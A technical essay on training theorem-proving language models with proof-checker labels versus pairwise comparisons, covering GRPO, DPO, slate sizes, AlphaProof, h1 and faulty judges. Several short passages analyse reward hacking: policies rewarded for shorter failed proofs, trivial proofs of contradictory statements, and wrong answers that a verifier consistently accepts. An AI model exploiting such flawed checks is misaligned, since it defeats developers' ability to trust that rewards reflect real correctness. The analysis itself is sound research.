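Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores. People have no fixed scale for quality, their standards drift, and they make slips. A proof checker has a fixed scale of two values, set by the rules of the logic. The checker's generosity bᵢ and slip eᵢ are both zero in the equation for a rater's score, sᵢ = qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ.

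Time limits are an exception. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) allows Lean 15 seconds per proof. A valid proof that takes about that long might pass on an idle computer and fail on a busy one. Comparing proofs wouldn't help, because the comparison would rely on the same verdicts.

People can also sometimes compare two things without being able to measure either, but a proof checker can compare two proofs only by checking both. The comparison is computed from the two verdicts, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain any information about validity that they lack.

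So a developer gains nothing by using a proof checker to produce comparisons. How much the developer loses depends on the pass rate.

### What a comparison discards

Suppose the checker grades two responses from a policy with pass rate p. One label carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information, so two labels carry 2H(p). A comparison that reports ties loses only the difference between two valid proofs and two invalid ones. If a coin toss settles ties, the result carries just 2p(1 − p) bits about the labels, which is also the probability that the pair is mixed.

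| Pass rate p | Two labels | Comparison with ties reported | Comparison with ties settled by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.162 bits | 0.160 bits | 0.020 bits |
| 0.25 | 1.62 bits | 1.33 bits | 0.375 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

At a pass rate of 0.01, reporting ties loses only about 1% of the information, because a tie almost certainly means two failures. Breaking ties by coin toss loses nearly 90%. The calculation assumes that the learner already knows the pass rate and can therefore guess whether a tie means two passes or two failures.

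A developer also saves no checks by discarding the labels. Computing a comparison requires both verdicts, and a developer who stores the verdicts on k responses can work out every pair from k checks. Wang and colleagues warn against asking human judges about every response the learner generates, because the work grows with the length of training and training has to pause for the answers. An automatic checker removes the human work, but Foster and colleagues point out that formal verification can take so much computation that rewards are scarcer than responses. Their learner can therefore leave some responses unchecked. If checks take a lot of computation, it makes even less sense to run two and keep only the order of the verdicts.

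### Forced choices between failed proofs

The argument from validity is strongest against a judge that must always pick a winner. At a pass rate of 0.01, about 980 of every 1,000 random pairs are ties, nearly all between two failed proofs. If the judge picks the valid proof in a mixed pair and the shorter one in a tie, length decides 98% of its preferences, and an empty file beats any other failed proof. A policy trained on these preferences would mostly learn to write shorter failed proofs.

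This isn't a problem for comparisons that a developer computes from a checker's verdicts, because the developer can drop ties or report them as ties, so no failed proof is ranked above another.

### Rare proofs and equal budgets

When valid proofs are rare, absolute rewards can seem far better than comparisons. If the pass rate is 0.01, a random pair is mixed with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. But 256 attempts contain at least one valid proof with probability

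1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92.4%.

This sets 256 responses against two. For a fair comparison, divide the same 256 attempts into 128 separate pairs. The probability that at least one pair is mixed is

1 − (1 − 0.0198)¹²⁸ ≈ 92.3%.

The difference of a tenth of a percentage point comes from the rare cases where every valid proof is paired with another valid proof. The rarity of valid proofs therefore justifies sampling many responses but gives little reason to label them absolutely. Hanneke and colleagues similarly say that with rewards of 1 and 0, it makes almost no difference whether a learner has one response per prompt or two, because in both cases the responses are often all good or all bad.

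Foster and colleagues prove a limit that also concerns the number of responses rather than the kind of feedback. It depends on how the original model compares with the best policy, meaning the one with the highest reward after a penalty for moving away from the original model. Their coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives a response and the probability that the original model gives it. C is roughly the number of responses a learner must draw from the original model to get a good one by chance. If a theorem has a single valid proof, which the original model finds 1% of the time and the best policy finds nearly always, C is about 100.

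They show that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of

min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

responses, where R_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. More rewards per prompt can't get around this limit.

The same theory also weakens the case for labelling many responses to each prompt. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, may have to draw a great many responses, but it requests rewards for only two per prompt. Two are enough because the theory assumes a linear relationship between a response's features and its reward, so evidence from one prompt applies to others. Where that assumption doesn't hold, a developer may need more labels on each theorem.

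### What the labels add at an equal budget

Suppose the 256 attempts include three valid proofs, and each falls into a different pair. The labels give an estimated pass rate of 3/256, or 1.2%. The comparisons give three mixed pairs out of 128, and the developer has to solve

2p(1 − p) = 3/128.

This equation has two solutions, 1.2% and 98.8%, and the pairs fit both equally well. Anyone who knows that the theorem is hard will choose the smaller one. Given that choice, the pairs estimate low pass rates almost as precisely as the labels do. When the true rate is 1%, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Near a pass rate of one half, the share of mixed pairs barely changes with p, so the pairs give a much less precise estimate. At a true rate of 40%, the standard error is about 3 points from the labels and 11 from the pairs.

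The winner of a mixed pair is a valid proof, so in this example either kind of feedback shows that the policy has solved the theorem. They differ when every pair is a tie. If all 256 attempts failed, the labels rule out a pass rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, while the pairs rule out only rates between about 1.2% and 98.8%. A developer therefore needs the labels to know to withhold an answer.

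Even 256 failures don't show that the theorem is false. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that deals with this by also looking for disproofs. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million Lean problems, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Because a bad translation can turn a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof tried at random either to prove or to disprove each statement during training. Each attempt could end in a proof or disproof checked by Lean, or in a timeout. A checked disproof explains why every attempted proof fails, but after a timeout the statement could still be true or false.

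Labels also let the learner compare each valid proof with every failure. Three valid proofs and 253 failures give 759 mixed pairs, which use all the labels but add no evidence beyond them. The 128 separate pairs contain only three mixed pairs. The other 125 are ties, so a learner that drops ties ignores 250 of its 256 responses.

Finally, a reward of 1 means the same thing on every theorem, so a developer can compare success rates across theorems. If the policy proves one theorem 95% of the time and another 1% of the time, the developer can shift attempts from the first to the second. AlphaProof likewise adjusts how much computation it uses for each problem.

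This advantage has limits, because a developer can use comparisons alone to find out which of two models has the higher pass rate. If model A proves a theorem 30% of the time and model B 20%, A's attempt beats B's with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% and loses with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. The margin of ten percentage points equals the difference in their pass rates, and the developer can average such margins over many theorems.

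The proof checker's labels also don't indicate which prompts matter more, a problem that Whitfill and Slocum raise. A valid proof earns a 1 whether it proves a trivial lemma or a famous conjecture. If one theorem is worth more than another, the developer has to add that information.

### A checker at deployment and a checker in training

If a developer can also run the checker after training, when users want proofs, the developer hardly needs to learn how to choose among responses, because the system can generate proofs until one passes. At a pass rate of 0.01, this takes 100 attempts on average, and 230 attempts are enough to succeed 90% of the time. If none passes, the system can report failure.

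AlphaProof searches for proofs using a neural network and the proof checker Lean. The network suggests steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, while Lean carries out each step and verifies the result. Hubert and colleagues increased the search time per problem from two minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips. This raised the share of International Mathematical Olympiad and Putnam competition problems that AlphaProof solved by more than ten percentage points.

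For problems that remained unsolved, the system generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on its attempts to prove them. This added another 15 points but took up to hundreds of chip-days per problem. The method requires the checker at deployment because nobody has graded proofs of the new variants in advance.

Other systems have a checker only during training. A model might learn from formal proofs and then answer users in ordinary English, which Lean can't check. Or a check might take too long while a user waits. The learner must then generalise from past verdicts, as in Hanneke and colleagues' theory, which uses a learned comparator to run a tournament among new responses.

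This is a much harder problem. For the same 90% success rate at a pass rate of 0.01, the guarantee requires 300 responses, which make 44,850 pairs, and the comparator may get at most about one mixed pair in 18,000 wrong. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, but a learner might succeed with a worse comparator. When the checker can examine the responses directly, no comparator is needed.

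A learner without the checker doesn't always need to predict the checker's verdicts. In Hanneke and colleagues' example with numbered answers, the learner could choose correctly between two answers by comparing them, even though it couldn't predict their labels.

The argument for absolute rewards therefore covers what feedback the learner should receive, but not whether it should use those rewards to predict labels, compare responses or choose in some other way.

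### Near misses, length and clarity

A verdict of valid or invalid leaves out much that a mathematician would care about. A nearly correct proof gets no credit, and a valid proof of ten lines gets the same reward of 1 as one of a thousand. A person comparing two proofs could take these differences into account.

An absolute reward can also score the parts of a proof separately. Lean reports where a proof goes wrong, and Kim and Yun use this to score each tactic, an instruction that carries out a single step. If the whole proof is valid, every tactic gets the full score. Otherwise, the tactics before the first error get one score, and those from the first error onwards get another.

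Take this attempt at the theorem that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A:

`constructor`
`exact h.right`
`exact h.right`

The first tactic splits the goal into B and A, the second proves B, and the third reuses the proof of B where Lean requires a proof of A. Kim and Yun's method would mark the first two as sound and the third as faulty. These marks are absolute because they depend only on this attempt.

In most of the experiments, training on these marks and the final verdict together worked better than training on the verdict alone. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, rose from 56.7% before the training to 59.2% after it. On another benchmark, ProofNet, its success rate barely changed, going from 19.1% to 19.0%.

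The marks are also a crude measure of how close an attempt came to a valid proof. Lean can accept a step that doesn't help complete the proof, and a mistake in the first line makes every later line count as wrong, even if correcting one word would repair the whole proof. Kim and Yun defend counting the later lines as wrong because the model wrote them as a continuation of an invalid proof.

An absolute reward can also reflect a proof's length. AlphaProof receives −1 for every tactic it applies, so a proof of five tactics scores −5 and one of eight scores −8. When a proof splits into separate subgoals, only the longest branch counts, so branches of three and five tactics contribute −5 instead of −8. These rewards have many possible values, so converting them into comparisons would lose the sizes of the differences as well as the meaning of a tie.

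Clarity is harder to score than validity. No rule of logic determines which of two valid proofs is easier to follow, and people who judge this face the usual difficulties with scores. A developer could use the checker to discard invalid proofs and then ask people to compare the rest for clarity. Comparisons may well work better than scores for that second step.

### Recovering the labels from comparisons

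The most serious objection is that the two kinds of feedback are nearly equivalent when the judge is perfect. The labels determine every comparison, and if the judge reports ties, the comparisons nearly always determine the labels.

In a slate of k proofs, comparing y₁ with each of the others recovers every label unless all k − 1 comparisons are ties. If they all tie, the proofs are either all correct or all incorrect, and one absolute label or one comparison with an anchor would supply that missing bit.

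Wang and colleagues allow comparisons only between responses that the learner has produced, because people may struggle to judge artificial ones such as random pixels. A proof checker can process artificial responses, so an empty file can serve as the anchor. The developer already knows that the empty file is invalid, so comparing a new proof with it takes only one new check, which answers the objection that every comparison needs two.

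Foster and colleagues themselves say that when N is two, the settings are closely related and algorithms for one adapt easily to the other. Their version of DPO for absolute rewards shows how close they are. Let

Δ = β log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)),

where π_ref is the original model, so that Δ measures how far training has moved the policy towards y₁ and away from y₂. Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(Δ) when y₁ is the preferred response. The version for absolute rewards minimises

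(Δ − (r₁ − r₂))².

This learner receives two absolute rewards but uses only their difference. A pair of failed proofs and a pair of valid ones both give a difference of zero, so they have the same effect on training. Receiving absolute rewards is therefore no advantage if the algorithm ignores their level.

Foster and colleagues find that switching SpannerSampling from absolute rewards to preferences multiplies the amount of data in its theoretical guarantee by exp(R_max). They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which describes a proof checker badly. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model implies that a valid proof beats an invalid one only 73% of the time, and that either of two invalid proofs is equally likely to win. No finite gap between the rewards makes the valid proof win every time, and making it win 99.9% of the time takes a gap of about 6.9, which makes exp(R_max)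 about 1,000.

Foster and colleagues trace the growth of this factor to a step in the proof that converts one loss function into another. It isn't evidence that accurate comparisons are harder to learn from, since a judge that makes fewer mistakes shouldn't be. But it justifies their claim about realism, at least if the alternative is the preference model that theorists normally use. A comparator with no errors and an option to report ties would be just as realistic.

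The argument for absolute rewards is thus that they take less work. Comparisons can teach a learner everything that a proof checker's labels can if the developer adds a tie option and an anchor and chooses the pairs carefully, but this would only reproduce the 1s and 0s that the checker has already returned.

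## Training on many checked attempts

Several widely used training algorithms take a set of attempts at one theorem and subtract the set's average reward from each attempt's reward before updating the model. This turns the proof checker's labels back into comparisons between attempts. The absolute level of the rewards then matters mainly for deciding which theorems to attempt and how often.

### From a label to an update

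Policy gradient methods change the policy after each response in the direction

r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x),

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the model's parameters that makes response y more likely fastest. With labels of 1 and 0, each valid proof becomes more likely and a failed proof changes nothing. On average, these updates raise the pass rate. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend the simplest such method, REINFORCE, for training language models on human feedback. PPO treats each piece of text as a separate action, but the reward arrives only when the response is complete, so they treat the whole response as one action.

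Individual updates are noisy. The learner can reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline b from the reward:

(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x).

As long as b doesn't depend on y, it cancels out on average, like a constant added to every reward. If a policy's only adjustable number is the log-odds of producing a valid proof, and its pass rate is 0.25, then ∇ log π is 0.75 for a valid proof and −0.25 for an invalid one.

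| Baseline b | Update from a valid proof | Update from an invalid proof | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| −10 | 8.25 | −2.5 | 0.1875 |

When the baseline equals the pass rate, the policy also learns from failed proofs, which become less likely, and the updates vary less. A baseline of −10 has the same effect as adding 10 to every reward, which makes the updates noisier, as it does in PPO.

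### A baseline from the other responses

The learner doesn't know the pass rate, but it can estimate it from the slate. The leave-one-out method gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the other k − 1 responses)

and multiplies ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) by it. For the four candidate proofs, with labels (1, 0, 0, 0), the valid proof gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each failed one gets 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps its baseline independent of it, so the average update remains correct.

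The leave-one-out advantage is also an average of comparisons, because subtracting the mean of the other rewards from rᵢ gives the same number as averaging the differences rᵢ − rⱼ over the other responses. With labels of 1 and 0, each difference is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Each failed proof in the example loses once and ties twice, so its advantage is again −⅓.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the method on writing summaries and on giving helpful and harmless answers. It outperformed PPO, DPO and a method that trains only on the best response in each slate, on every dataset and model they tested. The rewards came from a model trained on human preferences, so these results support the algorithm but are not evidence about proof checkers.

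### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, subtracts the mean of the whole slate and then divides by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Developers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Like PPO, GRPO limits the size of each update, but it doesn't need PPO's separate model for estimating average rewards.

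Suppose one proof in eight is valid. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The valid proof gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each failed one gets −0.125/0.331 ≈ −0.38. With one valid proof out of two, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

| Valid proofs out of eight | Leave-one-out, valid | Leave-one-out, invalid | GRPO, valid | GRPO, invalid |
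|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Subtracting the mean makes each reward relative to the others for the same prompt, so labels of 11 and 10 would produce the same advantages as labels of 1 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so labels of 100 and 0 would produce the same advantages too.

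Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each theorem gets. Subtracting the mean reward of all k proofs, instead of the mean of the others, only multiplies every advantage by (k − 1)/k, which is the same for every theorem. With the division, GRPO's advantages are about 2.6 times the leave-one-out ones when one or seven of eight proofs are valid, but only 1.75 times when four are. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to theorems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always proves.

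### How GRPO compares valid proofs with invalid ones

Let p̂ be the share of valid proofs in a slate. If we ignore the limit on the size of updates, GRPO changes the policy in the direction

√(p̂(1 − p̂)) × (average ∇ log π of the valid proofs − average ∇ log π of the invalid ones).

The difference between the two averages equals the average difference over all mixed pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives this form of GRPO, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that DPO's update is also a weighted sum of differences within pairs.

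A learner given every pairwise comparison in the slate, including ties, could compute exactly the same update. If the slate contains both passing and failing attempts, the learner can work out each attempt's label from the comparisons, and otherwise the update is zero. So a developer can give GRPO absolute rewards, but its updates use only information that comparisons could also provide.

GRPO weights every mixed pair in a slate equally, while DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well, so the two can move the policy in different directions even when they use the same pairs. GRPO also keeps sampling new responses from the current policy, whereas DPO usually trains on pairs collected beforehand.

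### Two attempts instead of sixteen

With two attempts per problem, GRPO is almost exactly a pairwise method. If one attempt is valid and the other isn't, the valid one gets +1 and the invalid one gets −1. If both are valid or both are invalid, the pair has no effect. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two attempts could replace the usual larger groups.

They trained language models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using either two or sixteen responses per prompt. They then tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 32 answers to every question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five benchmarks.

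| Model and training data | Before training | Two attempts | Sixteen attempts | Training time, two against sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 h against 8.5 h |
| Qwen-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 h against 9.3 h |
| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 h against 38.4 h |
| Qwen-1.5B, DAPO-Math subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 h against 13.3 h |
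| Qwen-7B, DAPO-Math subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 h against 17.7 h |

Wu and colleagues report that training with two attempts retained 98.1% of the performance of training with sixteen, using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the time. But the 98.1% includes what the models could do before training. DS-1.5B gained 9.0 points with two attempts and 10.5 with sixteen, so it improved about 85% as much. After training with two attempts, it was also less likely to solve an AIME 2025 competition problem at least once in 32 tries (46.8%, against 56.4% with sixteen).

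Two attempts per prompt work so well partly because a learner normally averages updates over many prompts. If the number of responses in each batch is fixed, making fewer attempts per prompt leaves room for more prompts, so the noise in the combined update needn't grow. Wu and colleagues also argue that making fewer attempts at a time doesn't reduce the chance of solving hard problems. Eight visits to a problem with two attempts each give as many chances as one visit with sixteen, and the policy may improve between visits. But this argument assumes that both learners generate the same number of responses, and in their main experiment the learner with two attempts generated only 0.15 million, against 1.2 million for the learner with sixteen.

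The number of attempts per prompt also affects how much each prompt counts. With two attempts and a pass rate of p, a valid response gets an average advantage of 1 − p, because the other response fails with that probability, and an invalid one gets −p. With a very large number of attempts, the advantages equal these values divided by √(p(1 − p)), which makes them about 10 times larger at a pass rate of 0.01 but only twice as large at 0.5. Changing the number of attempts in the experiment therefore also changed the relative weight of hard and easy problems. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the extra weight is useful.

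Their results suggest that a learner can do well with comparisons derived from a checker's verdicts. They don't show that it could do as well with comparisons from a person or a language model, because a program had checked both responses in every pair.

### The case for larger slates

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *BroRL* for sampling many more responses per prompt. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 responses per prompt. Further training with 512 responses improved its mathematics results again, while further training with 16 made them worse.

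They explain this with a simplified model of one training step, in which the policy chooses a single token, or piece of text. Raising the probability of correct tokens in the sample and lowering that of incorrect ones always helps. But the update also changes the probabilities of tokens outside the sample, and this can reduce the total probability of correct ones. For a token with probability p, the expected size of this effect after N draws is proportional to

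p²(1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 0.01, 85% of the effect remains after 16 draws, but only 0.6% after 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, larger samples raised the probability of correct tokens faster and eventually stopped any of them from becoming less likely. But every run had 1,000 steps, so runs with larger samples also used more data.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt on models with 7 billion parameters. When the number of different prompts was fixed, more responses per prompt also gave better performance. When the amount of computation was fixed, fewer responses worked better on low compute budgets and more responses worked better on high ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compares 2, 4 and 8 responses per prompt and reports that training fluctuated most with 2.

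A developer can also generate many responses but train on only some of them. Generating responses is easy to split across machines, while updating the model takes more memory and communication. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* proposes keeping the subset whose rewards vary most. With labels of 1 and 0, that means balancing valid and invalid proofs as evenly as possible. If 5 of 64 proofs are valid and the developer can train on ten, they keep all five valid proofs and five invalid ones. GRPO with this selection reached the peak accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times faster.

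These findings are compatible with the success of training on two attempts per prompt. A few attempts per prompt can be enough while many prompts still produce both a valid response and a failure. Once the policy has mastered the easy prompts and rarely solves the rest, it may need hundreds of attempts at a prompt to produce one valid response to compare with the failures.

### Slates that teach nothing

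If every proof in a slate fails, every reward equals the mean of 0 and every advantage is zero. If every proof succeeds, the mean is 1 and the advantages are again zero. In both cases the developer has paid for the responses and the checks without getting any update. The probability of this is

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ.

At a pass rate of 0.01, the attempts all pass or all fail in 98% of slates of two, 85% of slates of sixteen and 0.6% of slates of 512. At a pass rate of 0.9, this happens in 82% of slates of two and 19% of slates of sixteen.

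A fixed baseline would produce an update from these slates. If the baseline were 0.3, every response in an all-fail slate would have an advantage of −0.3, so training would make all of them less likely. But the failures don't show which responses would be valid, so much of the probability they lose could move to other failures.

A proof checker gives two failed proofs the same verdict, but more detailed rewards, such as the marks for individual steps used by Kim and Yun, can differ between them. A learner could use these marks to favour the failed attempt with more correct steps.

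A common remedy, used by Liu and colleagues, is to discard a prompt's attempts when they are all valid or all invalid. Wu and colleagues tried replacing discarded pairs of attempts with new ones. In longer training runs, two attempts per prompt with this replacement outperformed sixteen attempts per prompt and took less time.

A tie among all the responses is enough reason to discard such slates, but the learner needs the absolute reward to choose between allowing more attempts and moving on to a harder theorem. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which the policy solves a hard problem only on its tenth attempt, while two to four attempts at an easier problem already produce both correct and incorrect answers. Eight attempts at each problem would be more than the easier one needs and would miss the only success on the harder one.

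The developer can allocate attempts better by keeping a running estimate of each theorem's pass rate. The estimates need updating because a theorem that was too hard at the start of training may become useful later and eventually too easy. With only pairwise comparisons, the developer would need an anchor or one absolute label to tell which theorems should get more attempts.

### Learning from pairs or single labels

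A developer can also train on the checker's verdicts with DPO by pairing valid proofs with failed ones. The loss is again −log σ(Δ), where Δ measures how far training has moved the policy towards the valid proof and away from the failed one.

The loss depends only on Δ, so training can reduce the loss while making both proofs less likely. Suppose the valid proof becomes half as likely and the failed one a tenth as likely. The ratio of the valid proof's probability to the failed one's is then five times what it was, so Δ rises and the loss falls. The lost probability could go to other valid proofs or to new failures, and the loss for this pair is the same either way.

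Other methods accept labelled responses one at a time. The simplest trains the model to imitate the proofs that the checker accepted. If the developer samples new proofs from the current policy and uses every accepted one, this method is the policy gradient with a baseline of zero. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation can use both accepted and failed proofs.

The methods differ in what they can learn from a slate of four.

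| Method | One valid, three invalid | All valid | All invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate accepted proofs | Learns from the valid proof | Learns from all four | No data |
| DPO on mixed pairs | Learns from three pairs | No data | No data |
| GRPO | Advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 | No update | No update |
| Kahneman-Tversky optimisation | One good label, three bad | Four good labels | Four bad labels |

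Single labels are therefore more convenient when a developer has checked proofs but few theorems with both successful and failed attempts. This convenience doesn't show that they train better models. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the leave-one-out method outperformed both DPO and imitation of the best responses, but DPO used fixed pairs and imitation ignored most of the samples. An experiment would have to give each method the same proofs and the same amount of computation to isolate the effect of the feedback format.

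### What theorem-proving systems do

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual reward in theorem proving as a binary signal on a completed proof. The paper traces reinforcement learning in Lean back to expert iteration, in which a model searches for proofs and then trains on those it finds. Later systems use the checker's result in other ways.

| System | Date of result | Reward in training | Attempts | Result |
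|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | July 2024 | −1 for each tactic | Days of search and training on variants | 3 of 6 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 1 if Lean accepts the proof, otherwise 0 | 32 per theorem in training, up to 8,192 in testing | 88.9% of MiniF2F |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | Based on Lean's verdict | Repeated calls to Lean during an attempt | 88% of PutnamBench |
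| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 2026 | No additional training | One long run per problem | 670 of 672 PutnamBench problems |

AlphaProof's reward for each tactic favours short proofs as well as valid ones. Hubert and colleagues published the full account in *Nature* in 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reward is closer to a plain label of valid or invalid, because its developers trained it with GRPO on Lean's verdicts. They chose theorems that were hard for the starting model but still within its reach, which avoided many slates with no training signal. The trained model solved 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Eight months later, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% of the collection and 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 competition.

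The systems also differ in their starting models, training data, search methods and computing budgets, and none of these results isolates the effect of absolute rewards.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest documented results of 2026, without any training. Its program, also called h1, connects an existing language model to Lean. The model edits a proof file, and after every edit Lean returns errors and the remaining goals. When the model submits the file, a separate validator checks the proof against the original statement. If the validator rejects it, a language model summarises what worked and what failed, and the next round starts from that summary. The run continues until the validator accepts a proof or the money runs out.

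In h1, the verdict determines when to stop and Lean's error messages help the model revise its proof, but neither changes the model's parameters. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 PutnamBench problems in single runs and the last two with further attempts. Another system, Aleph Prover, had also solved the full set, at a cost of about $74 per problem compared with an estimated $17.86 for h1. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO and 90 of 100 hard algebra problems in FATE-X. It also settled eight of 236 research problems that a public collection listed as open.

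The number of attempts means little for a system like this, because successful runs went through up to 1,123 rounds of reflection, while an attempt in GRPO is a single response. Moalla and colleagues tested whether to extend a run or start again on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Single runs succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Groups of three shorter runs cost $202 to reach at least that rate, although repetition achieved higher rates at larger budgets.

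On the same 100 Putnam problems, h1 solved 69 and AxProverBase, a program that makes the model write a complete proof after each round of feedback, solved 18. Both used Gemini 3 Flash with a budget of $20 per problem, and Lean checked their proofs. Of AxProverBase's failed attempts to run a file through Lean, 42.2% stopped because the model had tried to import a library that didn't exist. That can't happen in h1, because its proof file already imports all of Lean's mathematical library.

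## Judges that are less reliable than a proof checker

Most tasks have no proof checker. Developers rely instead on software tests, answer keys and language models, and all of these judges make mistakes. Some mistakes disappear when the judge compares two responses rather than grading each separately, but others remain or get worse.

### Errors in pass/fail labels

Even a proof checker gives misleading labels if the formal statement misstates the problem. Suppose a problem concerns positive whole numbers, but its translation into Lean also includes zero. If the claim is false for zero, every attempt gets a reward of 0, however good its mathematics. If the translation contains two contradictory assumptions, anything can be proved from them, and a one- or two-line proof gets a reward of 1 without addressing the real problem.

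Besides letting faulty programs through, software tests can reject correct ones, such as a program that words an error message differently from the way the test expects. Checking against an answer key can likewise reject a correct answer written in a different form. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* examines math-verify, a rule-based program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. On 168 answers where math-verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI language model, o3 was right 94% of the time, according to human labels. The sample left out every case in which the two agreed, so 94% isn't o3's overall accuracy.

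The choice of verifier also affected training. On problems whose answers are hard for rules to check, training with math-verify barely raised a small model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks, from 35.2% to 35.7%. Using a language model trained to grade such answers instead raised it to 43.2%. On problems with easily checked answers, the two verifiers gave similar results, 39.6% and 40.9%. The language model could also read the reasoning behind each answer, so better answer matching may not explain the whole difference.

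Wrong acceptances do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of incorrect ones. At a pass rate of 0.01, it accepts about 6% of all responses, and only one in six of those is correct. Pairwise comparisons derived from these labels have the same fault, because the winner of a pair is whichever response the verifier accepted.

Suppose a judge accepts every correct response and, at random, 5% of incorrect ones. Correct responses then earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones an average of 0.05, so training is slower but still shifts the policy towards correct responses. But if the judge accepts one kind of incorrect response every time, training makes that kind more common.

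### Errors that a comparison cancels

As with human raters, an error shared by every score cancels when a judge compares two responses. A preference for some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, doesn't. If response i has quality qᵢ and an amount fᵢ of the feature, and the judge adds c points for each unit of it, the difference between two scores is

s₁ − s₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + c(f₁ − f₂).

When two responses are equally good, a judge comparing them will choose the one with a feature it happens to prefer, such as a confident tone. Suppose that tone adds 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. If the judge gives whole-number scores, responses it values at 6.0 and 6.2 both get a 6, but in a comparison the confident one wins every time.

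*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) measured what happens when a judge scores everything too high. The language model GPT-4o-mini assessed 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. In one method, the model scored each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared papers in pairs, and Huang and Zhou converted the results into Elo ratings, best known from chess, and rescaled them to the same range.

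Both methods ranked the papers about equally well. The correlation with human scores was 0.42 for single scores and 0.41 for Elo. But 97% of the single scores fell between 6 and 8, and the threshold for acceptance was 6. Single scoring therefore rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the threshold, while Elo rejected 66.4%.

Comparing papers removes this generosity, but so does raising the threshold. Huang and Zhou set each method's threshold to reject 59.5% of the 11,513 scored submissions, the same share that the reviewers rejected. Single scores then agreed with the reviewers' decisions slightly better than Elo did (0.112 against 0.079, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also took about a quarter as many calls to the model. Both methods were less accurate than rejecting every paper would have been. A developer would need some human decisions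 to find the right threshold.

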